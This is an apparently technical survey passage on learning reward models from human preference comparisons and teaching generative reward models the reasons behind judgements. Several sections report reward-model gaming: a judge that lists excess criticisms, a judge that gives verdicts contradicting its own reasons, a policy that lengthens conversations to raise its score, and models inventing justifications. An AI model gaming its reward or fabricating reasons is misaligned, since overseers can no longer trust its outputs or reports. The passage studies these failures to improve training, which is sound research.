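The difference between the two disagreement rates comes entirely from lasting differences between people. Asking InstructGPT's raters some questions twice would therefore have shown how much of their 27% disagreement reflected settled differences of opinion. (The calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent, so the second question has to come late enough for raters to have forgotten the first.)

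Telling the causes of disagreement apart takes a lot of data. For a single comparison where each quantity lies at least 0.1 from the threshold that would change the team's decision, Saravanan and colleagues derive a worst-case guarantee that requires about 61,000 anonymous labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 labels with an option to decline for 95% confidence. In their simulations, 512 anonymous labels per question and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to choose reliably between averaging out noise, personalising and asking for more information. Even that many labels would be impractical to collect for each prompt, so a team would have to pool results across a category, such as all questions about tone, and assume that disagreement has similar causes throughout it.

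### When the data omit what raters differ about

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, their mood and facts that only they could see. With hidden context, a single score per response has to combine conflicting judgements, and the standard fitting procedure determines how.

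Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Response | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority of raters prefers X to Y and X to Z, yet a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks Y first. With Z's score set to 0, X scores about 1.24 and Y about 1.55. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, when only 40% do.

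Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Fitting ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda count* after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in response a's score cannot reduce the loss, which requires

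average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is the average win rate of response a, and the left-hand side always rises with a's score. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score. In the example, the fitted model predicts that Y wins 58% of the time against X and 82% against Z. Both predictions are wrong, but their average matches Y's true average win rate of 70%.

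The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues also assumes that raters see every pair equally often. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, which can introduce further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them, because other comparisons shift the shared parameters toward the opposite ranking. That proof constructs such a case but does not show that it is common.

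Someone looking for a compromise might well choose Y, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank X last. A Borda ranking favours widely acceptable responses, and critics complain that it favours bland ones for the same reason. But the fitted ranking (Y, X, Z) would not suit a developer who wanted majority rule or the most accurate predictions of individual choices. It agrees with 67% of verdicts, while ranking the responses X, Y, Z would agree with 73%.

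Y's lead depends on how often Z is sampled, which is harder to defend. Suppose raters see X and Y equally often. Y comes first if Z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and X comes first if Z makes up less. The ranking can therefore change without anyone's opinion changing, just because the team's language model produces a response that hardly anybody wants more or less often.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) tested whether Borda rankings change with the mix of alternatives being compared, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimates of how strongly different groups favoured each answer. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. Most rankings were therefore stable, but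 this may not carry over to language models, because survey questions have only a few fixed answers, while a model can produce any number of paraphrases of the same weak answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

Routine data cleaning can also change the winner. If a team asks many people about each pair and keeps only the majority verdict, X wins both of its contests and comes first. A team that does this to remove noise has also replaced one voting rule with another. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each pair, as often happens in practice. However, one label cannot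 show a 60–40 majority, and in the example there is a 40% chance that the label favours Y over X.

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% camp falsely reports the ranking X, Z, Y, then Y's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and X wins with 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that contributors could also influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to provide. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who rate a public chatbot on political questions might.

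### Average benefit is out of reach

Many developers want the reward to measure the average benefit to the people concerned. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons are not, in general, enough to determine this average. They imagine an assistant for university applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most users choose answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

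Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point each when the assistant leaves it out. If the other 20% lose only 1 point each, the average benefit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the assistant was right to learn to leave it out. If they lose 20 points each because they miss out on university, the average is 0.8 − 4 = −3.2. In both cases, users who simply choose what they prefer split 80–20.

The loss can be large. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the best achievable average benefit with what a policy trained on comparisons delivers. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results in terms of η, which measures how sharply raters distinguish better responses from worse ones. When η is large and each rater supplies a single comparison, every method can fall short by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case, and Bradley-Terry fitting followed by unrestrained optimisation can fall short by at least about η.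 Nash learning achieves the lower figure by training a policy without scores, so that raters prefer its responses to any other policy's at least half the time. In the example above, it would choose X.

Ordinary carelessness does less damage to the ranking than influences that favour some responses over others, such as a camp's shared taste or the raters' common liking for confident answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward model ranks responses by average benefit if hidden context adds random errors that are independent, similarly distributed across responses, and meet a mild condition on the shape of their distribution.

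### Assuming the wrong model of the human

Bradley-Terry is a theory of how people choose, and teams can check its predictions. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it predicts that 88% will prefer A to C, because the odds multiply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when the data break this pattern, fitting finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving the most weight to the pairs compared most often.

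They also show that one common shortcut, taking preferred responses from one generator and rejected responses independently from another, always produces data that fit Bradley-Terry exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first generator is to produce it than the second. If the first generator uses an opening phrase more often than the second, the reward model will reward that phrase. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the scores measure quality.

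Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed theory of human behaviour is nearly right. They studied learners that infer what a person wants from demonstrations. They first showed that, with continuous actions, for any assumed theory and any dataset, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the theory but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value.

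The proof gives the person a quirk that the theory misses, at exactly the point the learner observes. In the example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines which numbers are rewarding. The person behaves as the theory predicts, except that when the parameter is below 0.001, they almost always pick from a tiny interval around one number. A learner who sees them pick that number should conclude that the parameter is below 0.001, but has no reason to do so without knowing about the quirk. Because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow, the theory can be almost perfect everywhere else.

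Hong and colleagues consider such humans unlikely, and they give a condition that rules them out. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. (Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the parameters, with some curvature c > 0.) Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

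so improving the theory steadily tightens the limit on the error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks. Still, when Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning, small errors in the theory never led to large errors in the reward. The same was true of a policy that imitated ten real people playing a lunar landing game. This is encouraging evidence, but each task had only one unknown parameter, far fewer than a language model's reward.

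For comparisons, the size of c depends on how strongly raters agree. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry likelihood is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when raters split evenly and 0.01 when 99% agree. Raising agreement from 50% to 50.9% changes the inferred reward gap by 0.04, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% changes the gap by 2.3.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If that is true and the developer ignores it, a real reward gap of 1 between two responses looks like 0.9, but a real gap of 5 looks like 2.8. The responses stay in the same order, so the reward model would still pick the best of several drafts. But large gaps shrink much more than small ones, so the policy gets too little credit for avoiding the worst responses.

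### Whether people judge results or decisions

Knox and colleagues question a different part of the usual theory. When people compare two stretches of behaviour, developers normally assume that they add up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues think people judge something closer to *regret*, meaning how much worse a stretch leaves the agent than the best possible behaviour would have. When actions have predictable results, this is

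regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation. They describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so adding up rewards favours the first. Regret favours the second, and most people probably would too.

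Knox and colleagues tested whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's preferences, using 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. The average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the choices people actually made, so the improvement was modest. Rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when datasets were small, but both models did well with larger ones. The regret model also requires people to recognise good decisions, which is difficult in fields they don't know.

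The two theories mostly predict the same choices between single answers, because two complete responses to the same prompt start from the same point and nothing comes after them. Their predictions can differ in longer conversations. A clarifying question, for example, gives the user nothing yet but may lead to a much better answer, so a rater will reward it if they judge decisions rather than results so far.

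*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge regret but developers treat the learned scores as ordinary rewards. If the regret scores are exact, the best decision at each turn gets 0 and every other decision gets less, so adding up the scores still favours the best decisions. But adding the same constant to every turn's score doesn't change comparisons between conversations of equal length, so those comparisons can't determine the constant. If the fitted constant is positive, the policy can raise its total score by making conversations longer.

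### What it costs to recover more

Storing an anonymous number for each rater is easy and lets a team link that rater's answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of tastes in a population, but one is not. The team can then choose a rule for combining those tastes. A longer history per person reveals more, but it also makes people easier to identify, and few datasets include many repeat questions.

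To measure the benefit of richer labels, Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups of raters who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on their choices. With anonymous labels, the model agreed with the average of the three tastes on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on pairs where all three groups made the same choice raised this to 93.9%. This approach needs a label from every group on every pair, and it discards the disputed pairs. If each of three groups is equally likely to choose either text, independently of the others, they all agree on only a quarter of pairs. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three groups, no method in the class they study that trains the policy directly on comparisons can use the disputed pairs and still guarantee the right policy. The alternative is to train one reward model per group and average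 the scores, which multiplies the compute and storage needed.

Even when nobody recorded the context of raters' choices, a reward model's predictions can show that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In their dataset, some raters had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the models were not given this instruction. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

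| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers ranked responses by its low end, so that a response some raters strongly disliked scored badly. This nearly halved the failures of the ordinary combined model but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. The models also attributed more of the variation in scores to hidden context when the two kinds of data were mixed. But a wide distribution doesn't show which context is missing, and ranking by the low end gives a minority of raters something close to a veto, which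 seems right for dangerous instructions but wrong for jokes.

Personalised models avoid the compromise by predicting each user's own choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a single model that infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons, which avoids training a separate model for each person. The new person still has to supply those comparisons, which may reveal little about their preferences on subjects they don't cover. Personalisation is also unsuitable where an answer affects other people or should be true regardless of taste. The model can learn that someone likes to be told they are right just as quickly as it learns that they like short answers.

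## Teaching a reward model the reasons behind a judgement

A choice between two responses doesn't record why the person made it, so a reward model can learn to make the same choices for different reasons. In 2026, several research groups tried to teach reward models the reasons as well as the choices. One group built a theory of human judgement into the model. Others had a generative reward model write out its reasons and rewarded it for giving the right ones. The evidence that these methods improve the reward model's reasons is stronger than the evidence that they improve the policies trained with it.

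### Building criteria into the score

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, start from a simple theory of judgement. A person reads a prompt and decides which criteria matter most, such as safety for a dangerous request. They then look at features of each response, such as its coherence, and combine criteria and features into a verdict. An ordinary reward model goes straight from the text to a score. VRM, short for variational reward modelling, puts two hidden quantities in between:

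w ~ Dirichlet(α(x))

z ~ Normal(μ(x, y), σ²(x, y))

score = r(w, z)

Here w is a list of positive weights, one per criterion, that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to express uncertainty about such a list. One part of the network takes the prompt x and outputs α, which determines the likely weights. Another part takes the prompt and the response y and outputs the mean and spread of the features z. The weights depend only on the prompt, so both responses in a comparison are scored with the same weighting.

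Nobody observes the weights or the features, so the network has to infer them. For a comparison with a chosen response c and a rejected response d, training minimises

loss = −E[log σ(r(w, z_c) − r(w, z_d))] + K + λ · KL(q(w|x) ‖ s)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over sampled values of w and z. K is the sum of three KL divergences, which measure how far the inferred distributions of w, z_c and z_d are from fixed defaults. Penalizing these divergences discourages the network from inferring more detail than it needs. The last term pulls the inferred weights q(w|x) toward a target list s, with strength λ.

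Liu and colleagues trained two policies with PPO, once against VRM and once against an ordinary reward model. The policies trained with VRM did better on nine of ten measures.

| Policy and test | Ordinary reward model | VRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 39.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 55.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 55.3% | 52.0% |
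| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 60.4% | 84.0% |

The figures are win rates against fixed opponents. Some of these gains are large, but they are weak evidence that VRM captures human judgement, because GPT-4 annotated the training data (UltraFeedback) and GPT-4o judged the finished policies.

The target weights are also doubtful. UltraFeedback rates each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and Liu and colleagues convert the preferred response's ratings into weights, so the criterion it scored highest on gets the most weight. Suppose truthfulness and helpfulness were the only criteria. Both responses are very truthful, with a standardised rating of +1, but the preferred one scores 0 for helpfulness and the other scores −2. Helpfulness must have decided the comparison, since the two don't differ in truthfulness, yet the method would give truthfulness 73% of the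 weight.

Removing this supervision, by setting λ to 0, hardly changed the reward model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that VRM can learn criteria without it. That may be right, but without supervision nothing makes a given weight represent truthfulness rather than, say, length. The gains could also come from the random sampling and the K penalty, which make it harder for a network to rely on incidental details. Testing a version with the hidden features but no weights would help separate these explanations, but the published ablations don't include one.

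Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how often VRM will misjudge new comparisons:

error on new comparisons ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)]

where N is the number of training comparisons and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Such limits normally tighten as data accumulate. But D adds up K over all N comparisons, so it grows along with N. If K averages k, the square root approaches √(k/2) however much data there is. To get nearly every comparison right, the hidden quantities must carry at least one yes-or-no answer's worth of information about each pair, which makes k at least ln 2, or 0.69. The limit on the error is then at least 59%, which is worse than guessing. VRM may well be a better reward model than the ordinary kind, but neither its theory nor its experiments show that imitating human criteria made it one.

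### Counting correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes down its reasons, so researchers can check them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *spurious correctness* for a correct verdict with unsound reasons, as when the judge chose the right medical answer because it had bullet points.

They measure spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons miss the decisive one. The *Fidelity Score* is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right, so

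Fidelity Score = ranking accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Another language model checks the reward model's reasons against a reference explanation. It identifies the factor that decided the comparison in the reference and looks for that factor in the reward model's reasons. If the deciding factor is a calculation error, a reason such as "A is more detailed than B" doesn't count.

Lai and colleagues applied this to two reward models with similar accuracy: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge responses.

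| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then trained the same Qwen3-8B policy against each reward model. At every step, the reward model compared the policy's response with a fixed response from another model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Responses that were much longer than the fixed one lost automatically. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

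Rewarding a generative reward model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse, yet developers usually train these models this way with reinforcement learning. When Lai and colleagues did this to Qwen3-14B, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9% and its Fidelity Score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The smaller Qwen3-8B also received this training, but its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

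Rewarding only the verdict teaches a reward model little about reasons, probably because a verdict is easy to get right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that a flawed method seldom produces the right answer to a maths problem, whereas a judge who guesses between two responses is right half the time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that training on verdicts alone raised from 18% to 62% the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other.

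R-Align changes the reward so that the reward model receives 1 if its verdict is correct and its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. This reduced the 14B model's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 to 29.2% and raised its accuracy to 76.3%. To test whether a policy benefits, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against six reward models and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. Its average before this training was 53.9.

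| Reward model | Policy's average, 8B reward model | Policy's average, 14B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

R-Align beat verdict-only training by a little over 2 points at both model sizes. Verdict-only training helped little at best, and at 8B it made the reward model slightly worse for training a policy.

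Four of the eight benchmarks test maths, science and coding, where answers can be checked without relying on a language model's judgement. On these, policies trained against the verdict-only reward models lost an average of 4.7 points (8B) and 2.4 points (14B) compared with the starting policy. Those trained with R-Align lost 1.7 and 0.9, so R-Align did less damage to skills the policy already had. But it did worse on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The policy's score there fell from 32.0 to 26.9 with the 8B R-Align model and to 30.3 with verdict-only training.

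### How far to trust the Fidelity Score

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, Fidelity Score correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Taken at face value, this means that a developer choosing a reward model should look at its reasons and largely ignore its accuracy.

However, the comparison involves very few reward models, and most are closely related. Six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but produced a policy that collapsed, strongly influences the result. When it is left out and the correlations on HelpSteer3 are recalculated from the six published averages, they are 0.90 for the Fidelity Score and 0.81 for accuracy, a difference that means little with six data points. RRM-32B is still a striking case because its accuracy didn't predict the collapse,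 but one case can't establish how often accuracy fails in this way.

It is also unclear whose reasons the Fidelity Score measures, because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from three human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it was told only which response was supposed to win and had to explain why. If it found no substantial difference between the responses, it was instructed to justify the choice by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting.

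Gemini-3-Pro also decided whether each reward model's reasons matched its own. Unsurprisingly, it had the lowest spurious correctness of the models tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. On PPE-Preference it had 1.6%, although it was less accurate there than Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human annotators on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This shows that Gemini-3-Pro can tell whether two explanations match, but not that people had the reasons it attributes to them.

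Two people can also have different good reasons for the same choice, and requiring a strict match with the reference would penalise one of them. Lai and colleagues think this is a minor problem in practice, because strong models from several companies mostly agree with the reference. But strong models might resemble one another more than they resemble people. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the best models scored 40% against human experts' reasons, which is consistent with that possibility, though the test was harder because it asked for every reason and not just the decisive one.

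### Learning from reasons that people wrote

Annotators for the HelpSteer3 dataset explained their choices in writing, which is unusual. RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, uses these explanations to train the reward model. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the annotator's explanation and the reward model's critique, then measures how much they overlap. The reward model gets 1 point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the overlap is greater than 0.5, and nothing for a wrong verdict, regardless of how good its critique is.

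Human critiques help a model judge whether reasoning is sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. GPT-5 mini classified only 49% of them correctly on its own, but 86% when it could compare them with what a person had written. On this small test, a developer who skipped the human explanations and asked a cheap model to judge the reasoning would do no better than chance.

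Most preference datasets contain no such explanations. RM-NLHF therefore trains a second model on the comparisons that have human critiques, then uses it to predict the bonus for those that don't. It has to keep training this second model alongside the reward model, because the predictions become less accurate as the reward model's critiques change in style. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus, probably because the same behaviour then received different rewards in different parts of the dataset.

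Adding the bonus raised a 7B reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The difference between the resulting policies was larger. After both policies had trained for 100 steps on the same prompts, four language-model judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers 52.3% of the time and the verdict-only policy's 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The lead ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to about 5 with Qwen3-max-thinking. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so its lead didn't come from a preference for long ones.

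*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a similar but stricter method. Wang and colleagues multiply the score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, which is higher when reasons that match the expert's are listed first. Their policy won 69.1% of creative-writing comparisons, against 62.0% for a policy trained with a verdict-only reward model. They suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge doesn't check. On a set of other difficult prompts, the win rates were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

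The reward model's improvement at giving reasons was partly specific to the training data. The share of human reasons it recovered rose from 25% to 37% on HelpSteer3, but only from 24% to 25% on creative-writing comparisons explained by different annotators. Training on verdicts alone lowered the creative-writing share to 17%, so on unfamiliar material the main benefit of training on reasons was avoiding that decline.

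Matching human reasons is itself a proxy that a model can exploit. When RM-NLHF rewarded the share of human arguments that a critique covered, the reward model learned to list as many criticisms as possible. Penalising irrelevant criticisms stopped this, but after longer training the model began to repeat the same criticism. In a trial of the stricter method that rewarded only the reasons, the reward model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the verdict did not affect the reward.

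RM-NLHF also provides some evidence that better reasons help outside policy training. A 7B language model solved 77.1% of the problems on a coding test. When a verdict-only reward model chose from eight attempts at each problem, the score fell to 75.0%, slightly worse than choosing at random. When RM-NLHF chose, the score rose to 86.0%. On a maths test, the two reward models differed by less than 2 points.

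### Scoring by written criteria

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for judging a response. Many rubric-based reward models write the list from the prompt alone. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the criteria that matter often become clear only when both responses are available. For example, a rubric for a history question is unlikely to mention invented quotations, but if only one answer contains one, that may decide which answer is better.

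RightDiff has a generative reward model work in four stages:

1. It lists the differences between the two responses, quotes the text that shows each one, and labels each as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into a short rubric.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion separately.
4. It weighs the results and chooses a winner.

Chen and colleagues had a larger language model write the training examples, and they took precautions to keep it from reasoning backwards from the answer. They didn't give it the human preference. They also had it write each rubric from the list of differences, without access to the responses, so that it couldn't design criteria around a response it already favoured. They then discarded examples whose verdict disagreed with the human label. R-Align's reference explanations, by contrast, mostly come from a model that was given the answer.

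The next stage was reinforcement learning, which multiplied a reward for the verdict by a reward for finding the same differences as the reference. The table shows results for an 8B model on HelpSteer3 comparisons where the human annotators agreed.

| Training | Accuracy | Reference reasons recovered | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
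| Then rewarded for verdict plus reasons | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Then rewarded for verdict times reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Verdict-only training again raised accuracy slightly while making the reasons much worse. Multiplying the two rewards worked better than adding them, because a sum still gives credit for plausible comments that lead to the wrong verdict. (These rates of spurious correctness aren't comparable with R-Align's, since a different language model prepared the reference reasons.)

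Multiplying the verdict reward by a score for the reasons also lets the model learn from easy comparisons. If eight sampled judgements all reach the right verdict, a verdict-only reward gives each of them 1, so their advantages are all zero and the update changes nothing. When the reasons count too, the better-argued judgements score above the average and become more likely.

Chen and colleagues used RightDiff to label preferences for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting policy averaged 48.7% on three win-rate measures, up from 40.3% before training and modestly ahead of the 47.1% achieved with the best of the other reward models. They don't report a policy trained with the verdict-only version of RightDiff, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from better reasons and how much from the worked examples or the four-stage format.

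Written criteria alone don't make a judge more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RightDiff averaged 81%, but three other rubric-based reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 72% and 76%, below the 79% averaged by ArmoRM, an ordinary scoring model of the same size. A rubric does let developers inspect and change the reasons for a judgement, which a single score does not. If a reward model is penalising answers for a disclaimer that the developer wants to keep, the developer can find the criterion responsible and rewrite it.

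A developer can also use a rubric to overrule the people it is meant to represent. Under RightDiff's instructions, length and decorative formatting don't count unless the prompt asks for them or the content is otherwise identical. Many raters do respond to formatting, so this rule deliberately departs from how they judge. That is reasonable if the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement and the designers think formatting shouldn't count, but it needs a better justification if the raters are supposed to have authority. The model also has to weigh the rubric's criteria itself rather than just count them, so a reader can see which criteria it applied but not exactly how much each one mattered.

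### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

One objection applies to all methods that use written explanations: people may make up the explanation after deciding. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and mostly infer their reasons afterwards, much as an outside observer would. A rater who preferred an answer because of its bullet points may sincerely write that it was more accurate. A reward model trained on that explanation would learn what people consider a respectable reason.

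People seem to know more about their choices than this suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied in nine ways, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 in one with films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

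Some participants used only one attribute, so they had the easier task of naming it. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and guess the weights. These observers did worse than the participants themselves, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Participants were less reliable about how they chose: between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

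Raters who compare chatbot answers are in a harder position than Morris and colleagues' participants. The raters have no list of nine labelled attributes, and they usually explain one choice at a time in their own words. They are also judging for someone else, while the participants chose what they themselves liked and knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing. The study gives more support to asking raters, after a batch of comparisons, how much accuracy, tone and length affected their choices than to trusting a paragraph about a single choice. It also suggests telling raters in advance that they will be asked.

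Language models can invent justifications. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a fact-checking model that can fill in text in any order, by fixing a wrong verdict and having the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict. In most of the others, the model defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic or invented facts. A similar problem arises when a model knows the right answer. *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict criminal sentences, reports that a teacher model shown the court's decision tended to reason backwards from it. When the teacher had to argue forwards from the facts, its student predicted sentences better and responded more sensibly to changes in the facts. These results are a reason to prefer RightDiff's precautions to reference explanations that start from the label.

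Researchers can test whether a model's reasons influence its verdict. *RFEval* (2026) inserts altered reasoning into a model's output and checks whether the model's stance changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changes a cue that should be irrelevant and checks that the ranking and explanation stay the same. A developer could run both tests on a generative reward model, the first by inserting an argument for the losing response into the model's reasoning and the second by adding bullet points to that response.

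The benchmark RM-Bench is close to the cue test because it pairs a sound answer with a more polished one that contains a deliberate error. Training on verdicts alone lowered RightDiff's RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%, while training on reasons as well raised it to 76.1%. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training on reasons beat verdict-only training by 2 to 3 points. These results are better evidence than any match between written explanations, because they show that the verdicts themselves depend less on polish.

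They also suggest the best reply to the objection, which is that an explanation can improve a reward model even if it didn't cause the rater's choice. Suppose a rater chose an answer for its layout but justified the choice by pointing to a wrong date in the other answer. If the date is wrong, training the reward model to find wrong dates makes it a better judge than the rater was at that moment. The reward model is then faithful to the judgement the rater would defend, which is arguably what a developer wants. The reply fails when the explanation is false or merely sounds respectable. If the date was right, for example, the reward model learns to flag errors that aren't there.

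*Judging the Justification* (2026) takes this idea further and doesn't use reference explanations. It checks whether a justification is valid and supports the verdict, then trains the reward model to prefer stronger justifications to weaker ones. This makes sense for judging a disputed date, but less so for judging a condolence message. Whether the message sounds cold depends on how people feel about it, and a valid argument can still fail to describe their reaction.

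### When reasons are worth collecting

Explanations take raters' time, and using them takes more computation. RM-NLHF's training steps took 17% to 26% longer than verdict-only steps. When a program can check the answers, money is better spent on the checker than on explanations. For simple matters of tone, a rater may have no reason to give beyond "I liked it more".

Collecting reasons is most worthwhile when a generative reward model will train a policy on open-ended work, where a good answer has to meet requirements that a quick judge might not check. Training such models only on verdicts repeatedly made their reasons worse, and three studies found better policies when the reasons counted in training too. None of the three studies had people judge the final policies, so the size of the benefit to users is uncertain.

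A team doesn't need explanations for every comparison. RM-NLHF learned from one dataset with human critiques and applied what it learned to datasets without critiques. Each explanation should point to something in the text that another person can verify, such as "the second step divides by the wrong number". The team can then discard explanations that fail the check, which removes the most harmful made-up explanations.

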